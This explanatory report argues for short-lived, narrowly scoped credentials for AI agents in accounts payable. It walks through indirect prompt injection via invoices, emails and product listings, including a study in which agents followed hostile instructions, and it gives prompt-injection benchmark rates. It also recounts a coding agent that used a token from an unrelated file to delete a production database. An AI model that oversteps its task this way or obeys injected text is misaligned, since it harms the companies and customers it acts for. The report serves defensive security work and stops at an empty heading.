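# Short-lived, narrowly scoped credentials for AI agents that work across several financial systems

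## What does an AI agent need in order to act in a financial system?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions in other computer systems and then carries them out. An agent that handles a company's bills has to open mail, check the accounts and send instructions to a bank. Each of those systems requires a credential, which is anything a program presents to prove that it may use a system, such as a password, key, token or certificate. The easiest credential to set up lasts for years and permits nearly everything. A short-lived, narrowly scoped credential stops working after minutes or hours and permits only a few actions, so a thief, a software fault or a deceived agent can do less damage with it.

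### How an agent acts

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools, which are operations that other software can perform, and describes the inputs each one takes. According to *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, the model writes a structured request to use a tool. Ordinary code, not the model, runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation as text.

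The request is a short message, which many agents send in the format of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. A sample message on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog contains little more than the name of a tool, "search", and one argument, "otters". A request to a bank could take the same form, with "create payment" as the tool and a payee, an amount and a currency as the arguments. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which proposes checking such requests before they take effect, treats the tool call as the point where text turns into action.

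After each result, the model either requests another tool or stops. In Anthropic's example, a user asks about the weather without naming a place. The model first requests a location tool, which returns "San Francisco, CA", and then passes that city to a weather tool. Paying a bill works the same way. The model gets the supplier's name from the invoice, uses it to look up an account number, and puts that number in the payment. Text from outsiders therefore enters the conversation at several points, and an attacker may have put instructions in some of it, which is known as prompt injection.

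An AI agent needs permissions as well as tools to pay anyone. Without permission at a bank, it could draft a payment but not make one. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists permissions among an agent's basic attributes, alongside its goals, model and tools.

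### An invoice for $18,400

In this invented example, a company's accounts-payable agent processes the bills the company owes. The agent uses five systems: a mailbox that receives invoices, the accounting ledger, the supplier master file (the company's list of suppliers and their bank details), and accounts at two banks, Bank A and Bank B. Norwood Packaging, a regular supplier, emails an invoice for $18,400. Paying it takes eight steps.

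| Step | System | What the agent must read | What the agent must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch the invoice | Mailbox | One message and its attachment | Nothing |
| 2. Check the invoice | Ledger | The purchase order, the delivery record and Norwood's earlier invoices | Nothing |
| 3. Record the debt | Ledger | Nothing further | One new entry of $18,400 |
| 4. Find out where to pay | Supplier master file | Norwood's bank details | Nothing |
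| 5. Choose the paying account | Bank A and Bank B | Two balances | Nothing |
| 6. Pay | Bank A | Nothing further | One payment of $18,400 to Norwood |
| 7. Confirm | Bank A | The status of that payment | Nothing |
| 8. Close the invoice | Ledger | Nothing further | The invoice's status, from open to paid |

Only three of the eight steps change anything. No step sends an email, edits a supplier's bank details or moves money out of Bank B. The account number in step 4 comes from the master file, where the company's staff entered it after checking it with Norwood, rather than from the invoice, where anyone can type any number.

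### Who is calling, and what may the caller do?

When Bank A receives the request in step 6, it must make two separate checks. Authentication establishes who is calling, which here means confirming that the request really comes from the company's accounts-payable agent. Authorization determines what the caller may do, which here means deciding whether that agent may pay $18,400 to Norwood from this account.

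Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, distinguish between the two because each can fail while the other succeeds. Bank A might correctly identify the agent and still let it make a payment that nobody at the company wanted. They also warn against treating the model's choice of a tool as permission. The model only proposes an action, and another part of the system must decide whether to allow it.

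Authentication needs something that an impostor cannot easily copy. The sample message from the Model Context Protocol includes the calling program's name, "my-app", but any program could write the same name. An agent's identity is also harder to define than a person's. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, distinguish the trained model, the configured agent with its instructions and tools, the running process, and the authority that a person or organization has delegated. Thousands of companies can use one model, and one configured agent can run as thousands of processes at once. Bank A would learn little from the model's name, so it needs to know which running program sent the request and which company that program acts for.

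### Passwords, keys and tokens

Anyone who logs in with a password can do everything the account's owner can do. If the company's treasurer gave the agent her password for Bank A, the agent could see the payroll and pay anyone she could pay. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists other problems with sharing passwords. The program has to store the password, typically in readable form. The owner cannot limit the program's access to part of her account or to a period of time. To shut out one program, she has to change the password, which also shuts out every other program that uses it.

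An application programming interface (API) is the part of a service that other programs call. An API key is a fixed secret string that lets whoever holds it call the service, usually until someone revokes it. The ledger might issue the company one key, and the agent's software would attach it to each request for a purchase order. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), criticizes such keys because they prove nothing about the caller's identity and give broad access to the service. Surapani and colleagues are a little milder, rating a fixed key's scope as coarse because it covers a whole account or one address at which the service accepts requests.

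OAuth, a standard edited by Hardt, replaces the shared secret with an access token. A server issues this credential for a limited time and specifies what its holder may do with it. For step 5, Bank A might issue the agent a token to read one account's balance for the next ten minutes. The treasurer approves this without sharing her password.

An access token that expires after ten minutes is inconvenient for an agent that checks the balance every morning. The agent's software can instead use a refresh token, a longer-lived credential, to obtain new access tokens without asking the treasurer again. Each new access token may have the same scope as the old one or a narrower one. Under Hardt's standard, the software sends the refresh token only to the server that issues tokens. In the example, the bank's balance service would receive only the ten-minute tokens, and the refresh token would need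 more secure storage than they do.

Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which anyone who has them can use without further proof of identity. If the agent's software writes its balance token into a log file, a contractor who reads the log can look up the company's balance until the token expires. NIST reports that people leave keys and tokens unprotected in logs and configuration files. A sender-constrained token avoids this weakness because it works only with a private key, which stays with its owner.

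Four properties determine how much any of these credentials is worth to its holder.

Scope is the set of actions and resources that a credential permits. A token might allow its holder to read balances at Bank A but not to create payments there. Scopes vary greatly in how precisely they describe an action. Surapani and colleagues note that a common scope such as "email.send" does not specify a recipient, and a scope for creating payments could similarly leave out Norwood and the $18,400.

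A token's audience is the one service for which it is valid. If the agent's software sends a Bank A token to Bank B by mistake, Bank B should reject it, and a Bank B employee who copies the token should not be able to use it at Bank B. This protection depends on each bank checking the audience of the tokens it receives.

A credential's expiry is the time when it automatically stops working. If Bank A issues a payment token at 10:00 that lasts ten minutes, someone who finds it at noon can't use it.

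Revocation means cancelling a credential before it expires. Unlike expiry, it requires someone to act. Suppose that on Tuesday a thief steals a laptop holding the company's ledger key, and the company finds out on Friday. It can revoke the key then, but the key worked for the three days in between.

### Least privilege

These properties share an underlying principle, least privilege, which means that every program should operate with only the permissions its job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder included it among their design principles for secure software in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). In step 2 of the example, the agent needs to read ledger records to compare them with the invoice. A credential that also lets it add entries gives it more access than that step requires, even though the agent will need to add an entry in the next step.

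How strictly the principle limits an agent therefore depends partly on how the job is defined. An agent whose job is "accounts payable" needs all the permissions in the table, for every supplier, all day, while an agent whose job is one step of one invoice needs a single permission for a few seconds. Organizations tend to grant more access than the job requires. The Australian Signals Directorate gives two examples: a calendar assistant that can open everyone's meetings instead of only the user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

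### Why an agent is not an ordinary service account

Companies have given credentials to programs for decades through service accounts, which belong to a program instead of a person. A typical service account might be used by a nightly job that downloads the day's transactions from Bank A and compares them with the ledger. The job makes the same calls in the same order every night, so its developer can read the code, list the permissions it uses and grant only those.

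Nobody can draw up the agent's list that way, because no code fixes its sequence of calls in advance. If Norwood's invoice shows $18,400 and the purchase order shows $17,900, the agent might search the mailbox for news of a price increase, open last month's invoice, or read a contract that no developer expected it to need. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates an agent as worse than a service account because it chooses its actions while running, from inputs its developer never saw, and because it can hand work to other agents. Surapani and colleagues add that each newly connected tool expands what the agent can do, with no change to its code.

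Repeating the task does not make an agent's behavior certain either. Otsuka and colleagues note that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. A hundred correct payments to Norwood are good evidence that the next one will be correct, but they give less certainty than reading the code of the nightly job.

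Least privilege is hard to apply to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict when deploying it, and standards bodies have not resolved the problem. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft NIST paper, asks how to do it. NCCoE, the NIST center that runs the work, is still inviting comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is the page's new abbreviation for what the draft called AI).

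Accounts payable is an easier case than most, though. The agent may need to read different records each time, but it always has to make the same three changes, two in the ledger and one at Bank A. A company can therefore give the agent some freedom in what it reads while strictly limiting what it changes. Broader read access still adds risk, because each extra document could contain hostile text or confidential information that the agent might leak.

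### Limits in time, scope and identity

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical organization that gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, when it deploys the agent. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all the agent's permissions. The attacker can alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because every action appears under the trusted agent's name.

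The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and considering other solutions for repetitive work. An $18,400 payment is hard to call low-risk. A company that still uses an agent for it can make the permission to pay Norwood expire minutes after the agent needs it. It can limit the credential for step 6 to a payment from one account at Bank A, with no access to Bank B. It can also divide the agent's credentials among separate identities, one that may only read, one that may only propose a payment, and one that may only execute a proposal after approval.

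## Why should an agent not hold permanent keys to several systems?

A developer could give the accounts-payable agent five permanent API keys, one for each of its systems. The agent would then have standing access, which is permission that exists whether or not a task needs it. The keys would work on a public holiday when no invoice is waiting, and they would permit much more than one payment of $18,400 to Norwood Packaging.

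### Three routes to damage

Someone may steal the keys. A thief who copies them from a log or a configuration file can use them from any computer, and the company's instructions to its agent do not restrict the thief. Because the keys are permanent, the thief can use them months later or sell them. How much the thief can read, change or pay depends on how much access the keys give.

An attacker can also manipulate the agent without stealing its keys, for instance by hiding instructions in an invoice. The resulting requests still come from the right program on the right machine. Because permanent keys are always valid, the attack can work whenever the invoice arrives. An agent with broad keys can be made to change a supplier's bank details while processing a bill.

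The remaining route involves no attacker. The agent misunderstands its task, or meets an obstacle and tries to get around it with a key it finds in a file. Permanent keys make this more likely because a key left over from last year's project still works. If the key also gives broad access, even a small mistake can do serious damage.

A defense against one route to misuse may do nothing against another. A sender-constrained token hinders a thief, but a manipulated agent can still use it because the agent's own software holds the private key. Better judgment in the model would reduce manipulation and error but wouldn't hinder a thief. Early expiry and narrow scope help against theft, manipulation and error, though expiry does little if the agent is deceived in the few minutes its credential is valid.

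### Twenty paths between five systems

Holding keys to several systems adds a danger that no single key has, because what the agent reads in one system can influence what it writes in another. If every key allows both reading and writing, *n* systems have *n*(*n* − 1) such paths. The company's five systems therefore have 5 × 4 = 20, and a sixth would add ten more.

The invoice job needs far fewer paths. The agent must read all five systems but change only the ledger and Bank A. Four other systems can influence each of those two, which makes eight paths. A task that may read one system and write to one other has a single path. Recording Norwood's debt could be such a task if the agent may read only the mailbox and write only to the ledger.

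Separate credentials limit the agent to a single path only if each task starts with a fresh context. If one conversation reads the mailbox with one credential and later pays with another, the email's text is still in the context when the model fills in the payment, so it can still influence what the agent does at Bank A. The company therefore has to limit the information that passes between tasks as well as each task's permissions.

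The number of paths does not measure risk. Few attackers would care about the path from Bank B's balance to the ledger, but the path that starts at a mailbox anyone can write to and ends at an account that holds money is an obvious target. The formula also counts only pairs of systems, although an attack can pass through three.

Suppose a forged email in Norwood's name announces a new bank account. The agent reads it using its mailbox key, then uses its key to the supplier master file to enter the new account number. The next day a genuine invoice arrives, and the agent uses its Bank A key to pay $18,400 to the account on file. Every request is authentic and within the agent's permissions. Bank A receives what looks like an ordinary payment to a regular supplier, and it has no access to the email that caused it. The harm comes from the three steps together, and none of the three systems can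 check that combination by itself.

*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026), a draft submitted to the body that develops internet standards, recommends watching for this kind of pattern across several agents, where actions that look harmless individually add up to theft. Monitoring may catch the pattern in time, but removing a permission is more certain. Here the company can remove the permission to edit suppliers' bank details without disrupting the invoice job, because no step of the job uses it.

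### The tokens stolen from Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported Google's finding that intruders stole those tokens and used them to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts from August 8 to at least August 18, 2025. The intruders did not need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce itself. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

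Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens on August 20, twelve days after the first known theft. The intruders may have had the tokens for longer. According to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, Salesloft confirmed that intruders had access to its development platform between March and June. If they took the tokens by the end of June, the tokens still worked more than five weeks later.

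Customers also learned of the theft late. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that Salesloft sent them a notice on August 20 asking them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, but did not mention the stolen tokens in it. Google issued a public warning on August 26.

According to Larsen and colleagues, the thieves also searched the exported Salesforce records for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud service and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage company. Customers' records contained such secrets, so permission to read one system could lead to access to others. The *n*(*n* − 1) formula omits these paths because it counts only the permissions that a company knowingly gives its agent.

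The thieves also had tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on August 9 to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. These tokens had a narrower scope, so the thieves could reach only the accounts specifically connected to Drift, and no others at the same company.

These were OAuth tokens, not API keys. A company gains little by replacing API keys with OAuth if its software stores refresh tokens that keep working until someone notices a theft.

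### Forty minutes of LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a free program that lets other software use many companies' language models, and it often holds the keys to all of them. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for about 40 minutes. The malicious code searched each computer for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to the attackers. Some victims had never chosen LiteLLM, because agent frameworks and other tools can install it automatically.

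Estimates of the damage differ. Hartman's draft gives more than 300 GB of compressed credentials and about 500,000 affected "corporate identities". The second figure is probably a misreading, since BleepingComputer's sources described about 500,000 separate thefts of data, many of them duplicates, and BleepingComputer could not confirm that number. Later evidence suggests fewer organizations were affected. CyberInsider's *LiteLLM breach data shows supply chain attack impacted 2488 firms* (2026) describes an archive of 433,909 files (153 GB) obtained by the security company Hudson Rock, which traced some of the files to 2,488 corporate domains. Another company, CloudSEK, linked a similar collection to more than 2,500 organizations. The Hacker News (2026) warns that CloudSEK's total is not a count of victims, since a match does not prove that anyone used the stolen credentials.

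The attack on LiteLLM was part of a larger campaign that began with Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security. Aqua had tried to shut the attackers out by replacing its credentials, but it missed some, and the attackers used the access they still had to publish a malicious version of Trivy. An advisory from the group that maintains Python's packaging tools says that this version exposed the token the attackers then used to publish the two LiteLLM releases. The Hacker News reports that the European Union's computer security team traced the theft of about 91.7 GB of data from a European Commission cloud account to the Trivy attack.

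The malicious releases were available for 40 minutes, but a permanent key they captured works until its owner replaces it. On July 2, a hundred days after the releases, the FBI warned that the thieves would probably use the stolen credentials long after the break-in. It advised organizations to replace every credential the malware could have reached and to switch from long-lived tokens to temporary ones.

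### A token in an unrelated file

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which sells software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. PocketOS's founder (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*) and an employee of Railway, which hosted the database (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*), both described the incident. Each had an interest in blaming someone else, so the facts they agree on deserve the most trust.

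The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. While working in a test environment, it ran into a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It looked for a Railway token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and deleted the volume with a single request. The volume held live customer data, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. Nobody had stolen the token or tricked the agent.

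PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. According to Crane, the company had no warning that the same token could delete a database. Abdelwahab confirms that the token gave access to the whole account, the broadest of Railway's four levels, and admits that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane says that Railway offered no way to limit a token to one environment or one kind of operation. Abdelwahab replies that a customer could limit a token to a single project, and even to one environment within it. That does not address Crane's point about operations. A narrow credential has to limit both where its holder can act and what the holder can do there. On Abdelwahab's description, a token for managing the live system's domains might still have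 been able to delete the live system's data.

Expiry would also have helped. If the token had stopped working once someone had finished changing the domains, it would have been useless by the time the agent found it.

Railway later recovered the data. It also changed its API so that deletions take effect only after 48 hours, as they already did on its website. A company whose agent sends money to the wrong account may have no such period to undo the mistake.

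### How long leaked keys keep working

When the thefts from Drift and LiteLLM became public, many owners replaced their credentials. Ordinary leaks get less attention, and two sets of measurements suggest that many leaked keys keep working for years.

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) tracks accidentally published secrets that still worked in 2022. Nearly 70% of them worked in January 2025, and over 64% did a year later. Its companion page, *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026), reports that 66% of secrets from 2023, 70% from 2024 and 77% from 2025 were still valid. If these groups are comparable, owners revoke about a quarter of leaked secrets fairly soon and very few after that. GitGuardian sells tools that find and manage leaked secrets, so it benefits from alarming figures, but it uses a simple test of whether each secret still works.

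*Keys on Doormats*, a university study by Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), searched about 10 million websites for keys to 14 services and confirmed 1,748 working keys. They included 277 keys for Stripe, a payment company, and credentials belonging to a major international bank. The keys had been public for 12 months on average, but this figure doesn't describe leaks in general because it leaves out keys that their owners had already revoked. After the researchers notified the owners, about half of the exposed keys disappeared within two weeks. Many owners evidently act once they know of a leak, but a permanent key gives them no protection until then.

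### How many agent connections use static keys

Most counts of agents' credentials are based on Model Context Protocol servers, each of which gives agents access to a tool or service. The counts vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

Some researchers read the servers' code to see which credential each server uses to reach the service behind it. Skverer (2025) did this in *State of MCP Server Security 2025* for Astrix, a company that sells security for programs' credentials. *From REST to MCP* (2025), an academic study, examined a smaller group of servers that pass requests to existing APIs. Other researchers tested live servers to see what a caller must present. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these tests in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, and *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports a smaller one.

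| Source | Servers examined | Static keys or tokens | OAuth | No credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skverer | Over 5,200, from their code | 53% | 8.5% | 12% |
| *From REST to MCP* | 87, from their code | 48.3% API keys, 17.2% bearer tokens | 10.3% | Not given |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live | 29.00% | 30.45% | 40.55% |
| *Exposed by Design* | 414 live | Not given separately | 8.2% | Not given separately |

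Astrix has a commercial interest in finding static keys, but the academic count from code is close to its figure. The live tests suggest a different problem, which is that many servers require no credentials from callers. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one let anyone query more than 5,000 customer records. Such a server may hold a permanent key to the system behind it, in which case anyone who finds the server can use the key.

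These keys also leak. SC Media reports that GitGuardian found more than 24,000 secrets in public configuration files for the protocol during its first full year. None of the four counts lists banks or accounting systems separately, so the share of financial connections that use static keys is unknown.

### NIST's case against shared, static and broad credentials

In *Back to the Future*, NIST argues that companies are repeating old mistakes with agents. It objects to shared credentials because they undermine accountability. If the treasurer gives the agent her password, Bank A's records will show that she made every payment, including those she never saw. NIST considers this especially serious in finance, where a company must be able to prove who authorized a transaction. It wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it.

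NIST points out that many agents exist only for the length of a task, while their static credentials remain valid afterward. An agent that pays one invoice might run for two minutes and leave behind a key that works for years.

Using OAuth does not by itself address NIST's warning about broad access, since modern systems can also grant too much. Even a strictly limited agent might find an "orphaned" credential, one that nobody manages any longer, and use it to gain more access. The company therefore has to find and cancel orphaned credentials as well as limit the agent's own.

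The post's argument is based on public comments and long experience with human users and ordinary software, and it includes no measurements of agents. The incidents still support it. PocketOS's agent behaved much as NIST describes, and the Drift thefts show how much damage modern tokens can allow.

### The case for permanent keys

A permanent key is easy to install but can be hard to remove once several programs depend on it and nobody has kept a list of those programs. Permanent keys are popular partly because they are simple, and NIST concedes that they are often the fastest way to get an agent working. That may justify using them in a trial with invented invoices and a copy of the ledger, but they become a problem if they stay in place after the trial succeeds. GitGuardian says that teams leave leaked secrets in place because replacing them might interrupt running systems.

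Unattended work is a better argument for permanent keys, but the agent still doesn't need to hold them. If it checks balances at six every morning, the treasurer can't approve each token, so some credential has to last overnight. That credential can stay with a credential broker, a service that keeps the long-lived secrets and issues short-lived, limited credentials to agents.

If the broker fails, the morning's payments may stop, whereas a permanent key would keep working. The broker also collects valuable secrets in one place, which made LiteLLM an attractive target. Hartman proposes separating the part of the broker that approves requests from the part that handles secrets, so that an attacker who takes over the first does not get the second. This reduces the risk but does not remove it. Still, a broker can run fixed code and does not need to read invoices, so a hostile document is much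 less likely to influence it than to influence an agent.

Old systems are the hardest case. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) notes that not every service supports OAuth, so many tools ask for long-term keys. The company's ledger might accept only a key of this kind. Hartman's draft suggests placing an intermediary between the agent and the ledger, which adds the key to each approved request and never shows it to the agent. As a last resort, the broker can lend the agent the real key and cancel it after the task. Hartman discourages this because the key stays valid indefinitely if the cancellation fails.

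An old ledger can justify having a permanent key, but it is a weak reason to give that key to the agent. An agent can reasonably hold a permanent key that is hardly worth stealing, such as one that can only read published exchange rates. A thief would learn nothing secret from it, and an agent that was deceived or made a mistake could not use it to change anything.

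## Why assume that documents and tool outputs carry hostile instructions?

The forged email about Norwood's new bank account could deceive a careless clerk as well as an agent. A clerk who found a line on an invoice ordering her to pay a stranger would probably show it to her manager, but a language model may simply obey it, and prompt injection exploits this further weakness.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection. In a direct attack, the user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, such as the developer's. In an indirect attack, the malicious instructions are in material that a tool supplies. The users of an accounts-payable agent are the company's own staff, so indirect attacks are the main concern here.

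### One stream of text

Before each step, the agent's software combines the developer's instructions, the treasurer's request, the invoice and the ledger's replies into one long sequence of text for the model. The model uses the whole sequence to work out what to write next. It has been trained to follow instructions, and nothing in the way it processes text restricts it to instructions from the right people.

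Database software once had a similar problem. If a website pasted a visitor's name into a database command, a visitor could type a command instead of a name, and the database would run it. Databases can now accept the command and the name separately and never run the name as a command. A language model has no separate input whose contents it will never treat as instructions.

Developers can put markers around the invoice and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them. Microsoft uses a version of this called spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Developers can also train a model to disregard instructions that appear in the wrong place. Both methods help, but a marker is only more text for the model to interpret, so it lowers the chance that the model obeys those instructions without eliminating it. The software vendor SuperAlign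 reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave this reason when it warned that prompt injection may never be fully solved inside the model.

### Where outsiders can write

An invoice is the obvious place for hostile text, because someone outside the company writes it. A PDF can also contain text that a person would not see, such as white letters on a white background, but that software extracts with the rest. Emails are just as exposed, because anyone can write to the address that receives invoices, and a forwarded message may include text from people the company has never dealt with.

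Payment references are easier to overlook. A stranger who sends the company one cent can usually attach a short message, which then appears on the company's bank statement. An agent that matches incoming payments to customers reads the stranger's message as part of a genuine statement from Bank A.

Many companies let suppliers enter their own contact details and notes in the supplier master file. Hostile text in one of those fields stays there, and the agent may read that text every time it pays the supplier. If the agent looks up a supplier's website or a product page, the site's owner controls what it reads.

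A tool's reply may carry hostile text because an attacker controls the tool, or because an uncompromised tool passes on what an outsider wrote. Suppose the agent copies the description from an invoice into the ledger in March. In April it opens the same entry to check for duplicates, and the text returns as a reply from the company's own accounting system. A company therefore can't treat text as safe because it comes from an internal system. It can be more confident about narrow types of data. If fixed code accepts only a number as the balance at Bank A, that field can't hold a sentence.

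Attackers already use indirect prompt injection against agents in real use. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) cites industry reports and academic studies of these attacks.

### False statements that contain no instruction

Louck and colleagues tested shopping agents that use AP2, Google's protocol for agent payments. AP2 requires digital signatures on the user's request, the shopping cart and the payment. The researchers played a dishonest merchant, who controls the text of a product listing but none of the signatures. They used the small Gemini models that AP2's sample agents run by default.

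In one attack, the listing contained an instruction to fetch another user's payment details, and the agent followed it 90% of the time. In another, which succeeded 56% of the time, the agent assembled a cart that did not match what the user had seen. The third attack placed a single claim in the listing, about stock or how one product was related to another, and gave the agent no instruction. The agent still switched from the cheaper item to a more expensive one 73.3% of the time, and every signature in the resulting purchase was valid.

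The third attack is the hardest to train against. A model can learn to reject commands in a product listing, but it has to read statements about products to do its job. Similarly, Norwood might write on an invoice that its prices rose in September, and this might be true. The agent can compare the claim with the purchase order, which Norwood can't edit, but it can't ignore every claim a supplier makes.

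The claim worked to some extent on all seventeen Google models tested. It worked only 1.2% of the time on one of the two models from other companies, so training can apparently produce resistance. Neither price nor general ability predicted resistance, so a company choosing a model for its accounts department would have to run its own tests for it.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone tricks into using that authority on their behalf. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a directory that also contained the computer's billing file. A user who could not write to the billing file directly asked the compiler to save some output there. The operating system allowed it because the compiler had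 permission, and the output overwrote the bills.

An agent that follows an attacker's text misuses authority it legitimately holds, as the compiler did. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) describes the problem this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

Suppose hostile text leads the accounts-payable agent to send $18,400 to a stranger. The token correctly passes every check at Bank A, but the bank can't determine from those checks why the agent chose that payee.

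Better proof of identity would not have protected Hardy's billing file either. The compiler needed a permission that came with the user's request and covered only the user's own files. For Bank A, the equivalent is a credential that permits this payment to Norwood instead of payments in general.

### How well models resist in 2026

Most tests of whether agents resist hostile instructions place those instructions in material an agent has to read, then count how often the agent follows them. AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich and their colleagues released in 2024, made this format common. In its banking tasks, an agent pays bills and reviews transactions while reading material that contains planted instructions to divert the money.

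The companies that sell the models publish most of the current figures, although the security firm Gray Swan supplies some of the attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the figures for the company's newest flagship model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5. VentureBeat and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* report on earlier Claude models. In the table, "safeguards" are extra protections, such as filters, that run alongside the model.

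| Source | Model and setting | Measured by | Could attackers adapt? | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, mixed tasks, with safeguards | Gray Swan with OpenAI | No, the attacks came from earlier contests | – | 8.5% within 15 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, indirect attacks | OpenAI | Unclear | 0.21% | – |
| Schneier on Security | Claude Opus 5, mixed tasks | Anthropic, on Gray Swan's test | Probably not | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
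| VentureBeat | Claude Opus 4.8, web browser | Anthropic | Unclear | 31.5%, or 0.5% with safeguards | – |
| VentureBeat | Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Anthropic | Unclear | 17.8% without safeguards | 78.6% within 200, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| The Decoder | Claude Opus 4.5, mixed tasks | Gray Swan | Unclear | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |

Claude Opus 5.5 replaced Opus 5 in September 2026. It matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). But the card also warns that the new model is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some circumstances.

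Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% are not a sound basis for ranking the two models, because OpenAI and Anthropic evidently did not run the same test under the same conditions. Both results come from Gray Swan's attacks and allow 15 attempts, but an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 27.0% in OpenAI's report and 20.0% in Anthropic's.

OpenAI's 0.21% also needs careful interpretation, because the attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI uses to both train and test its models, so Astra had been trained against similar attacks. At that rate, the chance that at least one of fifteen independent attempts succeeds is about 3%, well below the 8.5% for Gray Swan's attacks, though the scenarios differ.

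The setting can matter more than the model. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but attackers usually succeeded within 200 attempts when it operated a graphical interface. An agent that sends structured requests to Bank A is probably closer to the coding case, while one that clicks through the bank's website is closer to the graphical case. A company with an old bank may have to use the website.

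Cheaper models can also be worse at resisting hostile instructions. Invoice processing is repetitive, so a company may prefer a small, inexpensive model like Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic released in October 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that it largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On Gray Swan's test, however, it was less resistant than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and most of its remaining weakness was in graphical computer use.

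### The case for relying on the model

Models' resistance to prompt injection has improved quickly. In OpenAI's own test, the success rate of indirect attacks fell in one generation from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) argues that automated attackers let safety training keep pace with models' growing abilities. A company can use them to generate new attacks, train the next model to resist those attacks, and repeat the process. OpenAI has retired two older prompt injection tests because recent models almost always pass them.

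Filters add protection. With safeguards on, the success rate of browser attacks on Opus 4.8 fell from 31.5% to 0.5%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes the strongest result, in which attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios.

People are fallible too, and companies employ clerks even though criminals regularly trick them into paying forged invoices. A model that resists 998 of every 1,000 attacks may do better than a tired employee. Training also helps where credentials can't. If Norwood's listing leads an agent to choose the more expensive of two permitted products, no limit on permissions will correct the choice. Each strict limit may also block a legitimate payment or require someone's attention.

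These are good reasons to choose a resistant model and turn on its filters, but weaker reasons to give it broad access to a bank account. Attacks failed in all 129 scenarios, but if the true success rate were 2.3%, a test of that size would still find no successes about one time in twenty. Nor can any test guarantee that its scenarios resemble the attacks criminals will invent later. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

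### A hundred attempts

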